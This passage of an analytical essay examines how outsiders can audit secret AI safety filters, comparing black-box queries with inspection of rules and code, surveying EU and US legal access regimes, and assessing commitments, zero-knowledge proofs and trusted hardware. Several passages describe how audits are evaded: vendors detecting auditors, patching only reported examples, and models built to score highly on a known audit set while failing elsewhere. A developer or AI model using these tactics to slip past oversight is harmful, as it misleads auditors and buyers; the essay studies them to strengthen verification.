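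Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook of what reading the rules reveals and what it misses. Around 2017, a formula that helped rank posts in users' feeds gave reactions such as the angry face five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. An outside tester might have noticed a lot of angry posts without discovering why. An inspector would have seen the extra weight in the formula but could hardly have predicted its effect from that. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might at least have made the company justify its choice.

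Their argument is convincing for classifiers but much weaker for word lists and patterns. An inspector who has a list of blocked terms and the code that applies it can work out every decision that step of the filter will make, as Mayer and colleagues did with firewalls.

The same queries can also test very different systems. A buyer can send 5,000 labelled comments to five vendors and compare the results, even if one uses a word list and another a language model. Inspecting the five products would require five different kinds of expertise, and an inspector might have to start again whenever a vendor redesigned its filter. For this reason, Cen and Alur think access to everything a developer did is often unnecessary.

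Cen and Alur go too far, however, when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A vendor that recognises an auditor can give her different answers from the ones other users get, and even an honest vendor may run different filters on its website and its API. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a separate problem for auditors to solve.

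Casper and colleagues' best argument is that inspection can provide stronger evidence of absence than queries can. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics. With queries, she can only collect examples and look for signs of bias. If she could show that the model's internals contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, she would have much stronger evidence that it can't treat the two differently. The same reasoning is easier to apply to a conventional program. If a filter's code never receives the sender's account or anything connected with it, the filter can't contain an exemption like the one in step 2. An inspector might establish this in an afternoon, but no practical number of queries could.

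They also argue that records of a system's development help auditors trace faults to their causes and judge whether the developer acted responsibly. Internal test results, for instance, could show that a vendor knew its filter blocked harmless messages about gay people and released it anyway. Querying the filter could not reveal this, because its decisions would be the same whether or not the vendor knew.

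An auditor with the complete filter can both read its rules and run it. On her own computer, she can query it without rate limits and without the vendor watching. She should still send some of the same messages to the live service, since the vendor might have given her a different version from the one its customers use. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, either the copy or the way she runs it is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the versions match, because her copy could still lack a rarely used rule.

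How much access an auditor needs also depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that a filter follows the rules, the vendor gains nothing by giving her more information, since it could only help her prove a violation. The vendor has a good reason to open its files if she presumes that the filter breaks the rules, because it then has to convince her otherwise. A few thousand queries could be enough for either side to make its case about an error rate. But no number of correct answers could prove that a filter contains no secret exemption, so a vendor that had to prove this would have to show her the code.

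## What procurement rules and regulators require

The substitution argument's fourth premise is that the auditor has the permission she needs to send queries. Whether she does depends on copyright law, the vendor's terms and any contract she has with the vendor. Regulators also need legal powers, and the legislators who write those powers have to decide whether testing a system is enough or whether officials may also read its documents and code. One American agency considered almost the same question more than twenty years ago.

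### The encrypted blocklists

Around 2000, many American schools and libraries installed software that blocked pornography and other websites. The software's makers encrypted their long lists of blocked addresses. Critics suspected that the lists contained many harmless sites, and a few programmers decrypted them to find out. The lists could count as copyrighted works, so the programmers risked breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids getting around technical locks on such works.

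The Act allows exceptions. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommends kinds of work whose locks people may break for lawful purposes, and the Librarian of Congress decides. In 2000 the Librarian granted only two exemptions, one of them for filters' lists of blocked websites.

When the exemption came up again in 2003, its opponents argued that critics didn't need the lists because they could query the filters instead. Some makers' websites let anyone enter an address and see how the filter classified it. Researchers could also install the software and test a sample of sites. These filters were much simpler than today's.

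The Register, Marybeth Peters, concluded that looking up individual addresses was not an adequate substitute for the full list. She relied mainly on evidence from Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who had studied such lists and represented only himself.

With a look-up page, a critic can check only the addresses she thinks to enter. A filter might block 1 million of 100 million websites, with 5 per cent of those blocks being mistakes. Looking up all 100 million at one a second would take more than three years. If she looks up 10,000 random sites, she will find about 100 blocked ones, and her estimate of the share blocked by mistake could easily be off by four percentage points. With the decrypted list, she can check 10,000 blocked sites, which reduces the likely error to about 0.4 points. She might also notice blocks she would never have thought to look for, such as one on every site hosted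 by a particular company.

The 2003 exemption did not cover lists in software that only protects computers against damage or only blocks email. A modern safety filter could resemble either the covered or the excluded software. A list of insults is much like a list of pornographic websites, while a list of phrases that suggest an attempted cyberattack is closer to an antivirus program.

The exemption let critics break the encryption, but the Act separately banned distributing tools for breaking it, so each researcher had to know how to do it herself. The exemption also didn't require filter makers to hand over their lists or help anyone read them.

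The DMCA exemption for inspecting filtering software's blocklists lapsed in 2006. Its supporters asked for a renewal but relied on evidence from 2003, and the Copyright Office required a new case each time. Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, did not find that look-up pages for checking whether a site is blocked had become good enough, so the lapse doesn't support the argument that querying can replace inspection.

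The ruling carries over only partly to AI filters. Schools and libraries had the encrypted lists on their own computers, as programmers later had Copilot's list on theirs. Most AI vendors keep the configuration on their servers, so an exemption from copyright law doesn't help outside researchers, who have no copy of the rules to decrypt.

### Permission to send queries

In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. They feared that copyright law might prevent them from doing so without the vendor's consent. Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, recommended against the exemption. She concluded that it would not solve the researchers' difficulties, which came from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban on breaking digital locks. For example, an exemption does not oblige a vendor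 to restore a researcher's account that it suspended for violating its terms.

Such terms can prohibit automated queries, multiple accounts or attempts to discover how a service works. Any of these prohibitions would interfere with an audit like that of Twitch's AutoMod, which required the researchers to create 30 accounts. Vendors have legitimate reasons for some of these terms, since the same traffic could come from someone trying to evade the filter. But a vendor can also use them against a critic, who may lose access before collecting enough data.

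American researchers face less risk of prosecution than they once feared. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled on a plan by academics to test job sites for discrimination using false accounts. It found that merely breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the main federal law against hacking. The sites could still close the accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let eligible researchers study information that anyone can see on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited these researchers from collecting its public data themselves. The right covers posts that are already public, so it doesn't entitle a researcher to send a filter 100,000 messages and see which ones it blocks.

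Premise 4 is therefore most secure when the auditor is also the customer and has a contract that provides for testing. An outside auditor may have to rely on the vendor to tolerate even modest questions.

### Source code as a last resort

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an explicit rule about when officials may move from testing to inspection. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or help to run power grids. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with the law, have three ways to investigate them:

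1. They can obtain the system's documentation and the data sets the provider used to train and test it, as far as they need them for their work.
2. They can test the system. Under the EU's general rules on product checks, they may acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely.
3. They can demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and checks of the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

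The third step is in Article 74(13), and the authority has to give reasons for its request. The Commission's 2021 proposal required the request to be necessary and reasons to be given, but did not include the earlier steps. The final version is closer to what Google lobbied for in response to that draft, though lawmakers rejected Google's claim that better methods than reading the code would always exist.

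The power to use a cover identity is useful because an authority that buys access like any other customer gives the vendor less opportunity to prepare special answers. This addresses the first premise of the substitution argument, although the vendor might still notice an unusual pattern of queries.

Article 74 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. An authority that wants an error rate can usually get one from queries, so it would struggle to explain why it needs the code. It has a better case if it suspects a hidden exemption like step 2 of the invented filter. It could argue at the outset that testing is insufficient because no feasible number of queries would rule one out. The vendor could reply that its documents might show whether the exemption exists, and the authority would probably have to read those first.

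Source code may also be the wrong thing to ask for. The invented filter's code might only tell the computer to compare each message with a file that holds the 1,000 terms, and the exempt client's account number could be in a database. An authority would do better to ask for the terms and the account number as part of the documentation, which the Act requires to describe the system's general logic and main design choices. It is less clear whether the documentation must include every entry on a blocklist.

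Annex VII of the Act contains a similar sequence for notified bodies, independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A notified body examines the documentation and, if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, runs its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters once it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. For a classifier, this access is more useful than a right to source code, because the parameters determine the classifier's decisions. But the procedure mainly concerns biometric systems, and most providers of other high-risk systems on the Act's list assess their own systems.

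None of this would normally apply to the invented vendor, because a customer-service chatbot is not a high-risk system. But if a recruitment company put the same filter in front of a tool that ranks applicants, the filter might count as part of a high-risk system. An authority could then investigate why it blocks certain applicants' messages.

An authority can judge a high-risk system against the Act's requirements only once they apply to it. Under the Act as adopted, most of the requirements for such systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

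### Models and large platforms

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the AI Act gives the Commission the power to investigate, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. For an evaluation, it can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

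Article 92 is less restrictive than Article 74. The Commission must explain why it wants access, but it does not have to exhaust its tests before asking for code. Before the Commission requests access, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. The provider could explain there what its filter is supposed to block, and the Commission could then design queries to test whether it does.

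The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems on request. During an inspection, officials can require access to the algorithms and explanations of them. The companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises.

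An engineer's explanation is a different kind of evidence from query results or code. An engineer can tell an official that a filter blocks "gay" because of its training data, which the official could hardly learn from the classifier's weights. But the engineer may be mistaken or have reason to mislead. The Commission can reduce that risk by comparing the explanation with records and with the system's behaviour.

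In January 2025, while investigating X, the European Commission asked for internal documents about the system that recommends posts and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about future changes. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs so that it could examine content moderation directly. The preservation order was a sensible precaution, because later queries cannot show how a system behaved before it was changed.

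These powers cover a safety filter only if it belongs to a service the Commission has designated as very large. The hypothetical vendor, with several hundred small clients, would fall outside both this law and the strictest parts of the AI Act. Its clients would have to protect themselves through their contracts.

### What federal agencies ask for

The US government is a large enough customer to set its own terms. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-26-04 on buying large language models. It implements an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". The order requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

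Under the memo, agencies obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy and a card that describes the model or system. Vendors must also provide user guidance and a way to report bad output. The executive order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. It lets vendors show their neutrality by disclosing other information, such as their evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

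An agency could learn a good deal about a filter's written policy from these documents. If the filter is a language model that follows instructions, disclosing its system prompt would also reveal part of its configuration. An acceptable-use policy is much less informative about a filter built from word lists and thresholds, because it lists what users may not do, and the filter may block other things too.

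The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a more demanding contract clause. It circulated the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and published a heavily revised draft in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two.

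The March draft would have entitled the government to documents about a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", under a promise of confidentiality. A filter's threshold is plainly an operational parameter. However, contractors would have had to provide only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never written down why a name was on its blocklist would have had no explanation to hand over.

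In June GSA added an exception under which a contractor need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, as Letson and colleagues report. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the exception among the protections contractors gained. Vendors often regard their filters' rules as trade secrets, so an agency that asked for the invented filter's blocklist might get only a description of it, which makes testing more important under the draft.

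### Tests the vendor hasn't seen

Both drafts let the government run automated tests at any time without disclosing its benchmarks, test data or methods to the contractor. The March draft applies this right to the system "as deployed and configured for government users" and requires the contractor to supply the tools to run the tests on the live product.

Government testing under a procurement contract addresses several weaknesses of outside audits. The contract guarantees permission to test, so the vendor can't ban the auditor's account for sending too many queries. The government is the user as well as the auditor, so it tests the configuration its own staff will get. Because it can test again whenever it likes, a vendor gains little by improving the filter only temporarily.

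Other parts of the drafts help keep the questions secret after they reach the vendor's servers. The March draft classifies benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors may not use for training. The June draft requires technical controls that stop the contractor's staff from seeing government data. A dishonest vendor could still use a program to recognise the questions and treat them differently, but it would risk losing the contract.

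Undisclosed benchmarks work well for measuring how often a product makes mistakes, but some of the clause's other requirements concern things that tests can't reveal. Both drafts forbid a system to refuse a request because of the contractor's "discretionary policies", but the government can't use this rule to make anyone retrain a model or alter its weights. Suppose an agency asks a product to summarize posts from an extremist forum, and the product refuses. If a separate filter blocked the request under the vendor's own policy, the vendor would presumably have to change the filter, but if the model learned to refuse during training, the vendor might not have to do anything. The agency gets the same refusal either way, and the documents that would explain it may be trade secrets.

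Under the June draft, contractors also may not intentionally "introduce or embed" partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other configuration. A benchmark might show that a filter blocks criticism of one party more often than criticism of another, but an agency would need records or testimony to establish that this was intentional.

If a contractor violates the neutrality rules, the government can terminate the contract and charge the contractor some of the cost of removing the system. The June draft caps this charge and allows it only if the contractor failed to fix the problem after written notice. It also requires the government to disclose the basis for its decision. An agency that relies on a secret benchmark will have to explain what the product did wrong without revealing the test, perhaps by providing a few examples. The contractor might then fix only those examples,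 just as a vendor can add an auditor's test messages to a list of exceptions.

### Seven days' notice

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the output less truthful. The March draft requires the notice to describe the change, its purpose and how the contractor evaluated it. Both drafts require 30 days' notice of certain planned changes, such as adding a new service provider. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft extends this to other changes, including changes in data protection controls, and requires immediate notice of emergency changes.

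Required notices can reveal changes that repeated testing would probably miss, such as a new rule that affects one message in 100,000. They also give the reason for a change, which the agency can't learn by comparing answers. The agency can then focus its tests on whatever has changed.

However, the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the weakening. Suppose an update on 1 March accidentally stops the filter from recognising abuse in Polish, and the contractor discovers this on 1 June. The contractor then has until 8 June to report the problem, 99 days after the update. A contractor that seldom tests its filter will find fewer weakenings, and so have fewer to report, than one that tests carefully.

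The duty also does little about over-blocking. If the invented vendor adds another person's name to step 1, the change strengthens the guardrail in a sense, and one name may not degrade the product enough to count as material. The agency might therefore never receive a notice, even though the block would matter a great deal to the person named. The agency would have to find the block itself or ask for a list of the names, which the vendor could try to withhold.

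Many products combine components from several companies. Under the June draft, the main contractor must pass the relevant duties on to those companies or obtain attestations that they comply, and must report any violation it knows of within 72 hours. A contractor could therefore vouch for a filter without reading its rules, relying on an attestation from the company that made it. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026). A developer that publishes a free safety model may not know that a contractor has built a filter on it.

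The June text is a draft. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August to gather opinions before the agency acted. The clause would bind contractors only if GSA adopted it through formal rulemaking or as a "deviation", a departure from its standard contract terms. Other buyers can already borrow from the draft. For example, a shop that licenses a chatbot could ask for permission to test the live product itself and for prompt notice of changes to the filter.

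### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the others. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

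According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies later gave themselves until 31 December to hire an external auditor and form the internal team, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for the technical controls. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The clause on auditors commits each company to independent assessments of whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It doesn't grant auditors any particular kind of access, so a company could give its auditor only an account for sending queries.

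An auditor can't judge whether a filter is operating as intended without reading the policy it's meant to enforce. The accord's wording therefore seems to require at least some documents, though auditors can't rely on it to obtain them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) shows how much access a company can grant voluntarily. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it prefers to let evaluators see that information and share their conclusions. This is a form of secure inspection, and it depends on the company's continuing consent. Another signatory could give its evaluator much less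 access and still claim to have fulfilled the same commitment.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For instance, an evaluator might have helped design the controls, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points out. Desai also wants auditors to have enough evidence and the freedom to report unwelcome findings, and wants their reports to state what they examined and what they left out.

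That last recommendation would help anyone reading an audit of a filter. "We found no hidden exemptions" is much stronger evidence if the auditor read the code and the list of exempt accounts than if she only sent 3,000 queries from one account, which would show little, and readers can't tell from the conclusion alone which she did.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow it. The auditor would have a legal right to timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Unlike a European authority seeking source code, the auditor wouldn't have to exhaust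 other methods first.

Developers could impose security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on their premises and restricting her from taking notes or removing copies. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, which would have to describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information she reviewed.

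This yearly audit would test whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer whose framework set a low standard for biology filters could pass by meeting it. The bill therefore adds a second review for the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate.

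These licensed organisations would also have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften a finding before officials saw it. The House of Representatives bill requires each report to describe any material limit on the organisation's access. If a developer refused to let the reviewers see its filter's rules, the report would have to disclose that, and officials could weigh its conclusions accordingly.

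The bill lets developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms", which would presumably include filter rules. They would have to justify each redaction and send the unredacted version to the department. The public could then learn that someone had examined a filter's rules without seeing the rules.

All this applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would cover a filter meant to keep a frontier model from helping with biological weapons, but not one that stopped a chatbot whenever somebody typed "David Mayer".

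### Queries, documents and code

The rules differ in what they let an outsider examine and in how much force they have.

| Instrument | Force | Queries | Documents | Code or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption for blocklists | lapsed in 2006 | look-ups found inadequate | not covered | researchers could decrypt the list |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | law, with later start dates proposed | testing, even under a cover identity | full access where needed | source code as a last resort |
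| EU AI Act, Annex VII | law, mainly for biometric systems | certifier can run its own tests | examined first | trained model as a last resort |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | powers usable since August 2026 | evaluation through an API | on request | source code on a reasoned request |
| EU Digital Services Act | law for very large services | API access requested from X | records and explanations | access to algorithms |
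| US memo M-26-04 | instructions to federal agencies | no specific testing right | policies, cards and user guidance | weights avoided where practicable |
| US purchasing clause, June 2026 | draft | undisclosed benchmarks | required, except trade secrets | contractor may withhold |
| White House accord | voluntary | up to each company | up to each company | up to each company |
| FRONTIER Act | bill | access to systems | unredacted records | whatever is reasonably necessary |

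## Ways to check secret rules without publishing them

Buyers rarely have a legal right to read a filter's rules, and vendors rarely offer to show them. The case for secrecy depends on the premises that disclosure helps people evade the filter, that the rules are valuable property, and that auditors can do their work without seeing them.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing rules can help people evade them. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) give the example of the US tax agency, which looks for details in tax returns that have accompanied fraud in the past. If cheats knew these details, they would avoid them, and the agency would lose its clues. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) write in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that regulators run the same risk when they disclose their own algorithms.

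Disclosing some rules would hurt a vendor more than disclosing others. The format of card numbers is public, so publishing the invented filter's card pattern would reveal almost nothing new. The list of 1,000 terms is more sensitive, because a reader could immediately see which insults are missing.

The rules can also be valuable, since a competitor could copy a blocklist that took years to compile. Kroll and colleagues accept that businesses have a legitimate interest in guarding such secrets. But this is a reason to keep the rules from competitors, not from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

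It is hard to argue both that auditors can manage without the rules and that publishing them would help attackers evade the filter, because attackers can send queries too. If 10,000 queries reveal the rules to an auditor, they also reveal them to an attacker, so secrecy gives little protection. Secrecy protects the filter well when that many queries reveal hardly anything, but then querying is a poor substitute for reading the rules.

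A vendor can reply that an attacker needs only one gap, while an auditor must find all of them. Suppose a filter has 20 gaps, and each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any particular one. An attacker will need about 500 queries on average to find his first gap. An auditor will need about 36,000 to find all 20, and even then she won't know that there are only 20. Secrecy still helps the vendor, because the attacker may lose his account before he finds a gap.

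If finding every gap in a filter is much harder than finding one, an auditor who has to certify the filter needs something that attackers don't have. She could get higher rate limits or see the classifier's scores, but she will usually need to see the rules themselves. Defending secrecy on these grounds therefore means giving up the claim that auditors can manage without the rules. An auditor who only wants an error rate needs a random sample rather than a complete list of gaps, so she can do her work while the vendor keeps its rules secret.

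The fears of evasion and copying are therefore good reasons not to publish some rules, but weak reasons not to show them to anyone.

### Reading the rules in confidence

A vendor can let an inspector read the rules at the vendor's premises. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, using more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors also see their clients' secrets, under confidentiality clauses and legal rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

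An inspector can also work through a restricted interface, which runs her tests on the real system without letting her copy it. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, she develops her tests on a mock version, then submits them to run on the real one. For the invented filter, the mock version might contain ten made-up terms and a made-up account number. She could write a program that counts how many of 10 million personal names the filter blocks and how many accounts it exempts. The vendor would run it on the real files and return the two numbers. She would learn that the filter singles out one person and favours one client, but not who they are.

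Enough narrow questions could still reveal a whole list. Casper and colleagues warn that some measurements that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct a model. They propose a procedure for settling developers' objections to particular requests.

Confidential inspection can establish what the rules were on the day of the visit, but the public has to trust the inspector's skill and independence. If the inspector has only a restricted interface, she also has to trust the vendor to run her program honestly. With or without that restriction, the vendor could show her one set of files and use another.

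### Sealing the rules

A vendor can use a cryptographic commitment to bind itself to its rules without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues compare this to sealing a document in an envelope. The vendor publishes a short string computed from its rules. Nobody can work out the rules from the string, and the vendor can't later produce different rules that match it. If a court orders the vendor to disclose its rules, the court can check them against the string.

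A commitment alone doesn't show that the sealed rules are the ones in use. The vendor could seal a meaningless file, or destroy the key needed to open the commitment. A court would then know that the vendor had misbehaved, but not which rules it was hiding.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor prove a statement about the sealed contents without revealing them. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the vendor commits separately to the rules, the input and the decision, then proves that the rules produce that decision for that input. Suppose the vendor seals its configuration on 1 March and blocks a customer's message on 5 March. The proof lets the customer check that the sealed rules block her message. The vendor can't have added her name on 4 March without publishing a new commitment.

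These proofs support the substitution argument's first premise, since auditors and users can both check that the vendor applied the same sealed rules to their messages. But the invented filter would pass every check, because its sealed rules include the exemption for one client and the vendor applies them consistently. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity" and stress that it doesn't make the rules good.

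An auditor would have to ask for a different proof to expose the exemption, such as a proof that the rules never use the sender's account, which the vendor couldn't provide. She could also ask the vendor to prove that a particular name is not on any list. That proof doesn't involve running a neural network and should take little computation.

Other proofs concern how a vendor made its classifier. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its training data and finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request calculations on the sealed data and get the results with proofs. For example, an auditor could ask what share of the training examples containing "gay" had the label "abusive". The answer would test an explanation that Hartmann and colleagues suspected, but could not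 confirm, for the bias they found in moderation services.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one can take far longer than making the decision. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of a system called zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took 0.09 seconds to respond, and the proof for 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long.

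Costs vary enormously between systems. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these figures, which come from different hardware and security settings and so allow only a rough comparison:

| System | Model | Seconds of proving per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69–0.94 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 |
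| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 |

If a filter checked a million 100-token messages a day, proving every decision at zkLLM's rate would keep about 450 graphics processors running around the clock. At the rate of Attestable, a commercial system, it would take about 22. Proofs for small models that work on tables of data take even less computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that producing one takes less than a second and checking it takes 135 to 327 milliseconds.

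A vendor can save money by proving only a random sample of its decisions. If it proved 1 per cent of them at zkGPT's speed, decisions would take on average about 17 times as long as they would without proofs, compared with 1,600 times if it proved them all. A vendor that broke its sealed rules in 300 decisions would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught, provided it had to fix its answers before learning which ones it must prove. If it broke them only once, the chance would be 1 per cent. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* therefore recommends sampling for continuous monitoring, but not for checking a particular decision.

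### When a valid proof misleads

A valid proof can still mislead buyers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a developer proves that its secret model is accurate on an auditor's test set. If the developer sees the test set before sealing the model, it can construct training data that makes the model do well on that set and badly elsewhere. One model built for the study achieved over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

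One safeguard is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. The vendor should therefore seal its filter before the auditor chooses her messages. Even then, a proof that the filter handled 3,000 messages correctly is no better evidence than 3,000 honest answers to queries. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be one in a thousand.

### Trusted hardware

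Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement that identifies its exact code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to show that an AI agent's developer ran the advertised filter. The user computes a fingerprint of the filter's public code and compares it with the one in the signed statement. The arrangement slowed responses by an average of 34 per cent, and checking a statement took about 5 milliseconds. The rented computer cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

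Users have to trust the hardware and, in this case, Amazon, which ran it. They also get no assurance that the filter works well. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, which caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages in their experiment. They warn developers not to advertise their method as proof of safety.

The method needs public code, so a vendor with secret rules can't use it directly. But an inspector could read the filter confidentially and publish its fingerprint, and every customer could then check that the vendor was still running the version she had read. The fingerprint would have to cover the blocklist and the table of exempt accounts. In Jin and colleagues' design, the developer's own agent loads after the hardware has taken the fingerprint, and a blocklist loaded the same way could change without anyone noticing.

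### Publishing the policy or letting the buyer write it

A vendor can publish its full written policy and keep only the thresholds and other settings secret. This greatly helps auditors, who can then judge the filter's mistakes by the vendor's own standard. Attackers gain little from the policy, since they already know that the filter is meant to stop abuse. The vendor could also keep a sealed record of its threshold, so that it couldn't claim after a complaint that the number had always been different.

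Publishing the policy doesn't show that the configuration contains no other rules. The invented vendor's policy, for instance, doesn't mention the blocked name. A buyer could ask for a warranty that the filter blocks messages only for reasons stated in the policy. The vendor would then breach the contract if the filter blocked even one harmless message because of the name.

With a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the buyer writes the policy herself. She can run the model on her own computers, where no vendor can add a name or an exemption without her knowledge. She still has to test whether the model applies her policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3 per cent of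 the texts, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model.

The 46.3 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because a single wrong verdict makes the result for the whole text wrong. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy on each policy.

The model also writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy, so a buyer can't rely on it to show why a message was blocked. To limit costs in its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content a similar model will read. If a buyer did the same, the policy she wrote would be applied only to messages selected by a classifier whose criteria aren't written down.

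### Assurance schemes

Buyers who can't audit a vendor themselves can rely on a certificate. Some new schemes combine a review of the vendor's controls with repeated tests of its product. In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint assurance certification of this kind (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over its information systems, with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents.

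The organisations behind such schemes have a commercial interest in them. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, a start-up, raised $15 million to sell insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. An insurer has a reason to test carefully because it may have to pay claims if it certifies a bad product, but it also earns money from the companies it certifies. Desai, who praises the joint scheme, runs Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1.

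According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Such tests should be good at finding under-blocking but are less likely to reveal that a filter blocks a private individual's name. A fault that appears the day after a test could last three months. When the accounting firm KPMG got the certificate for one of its tools, a KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks.

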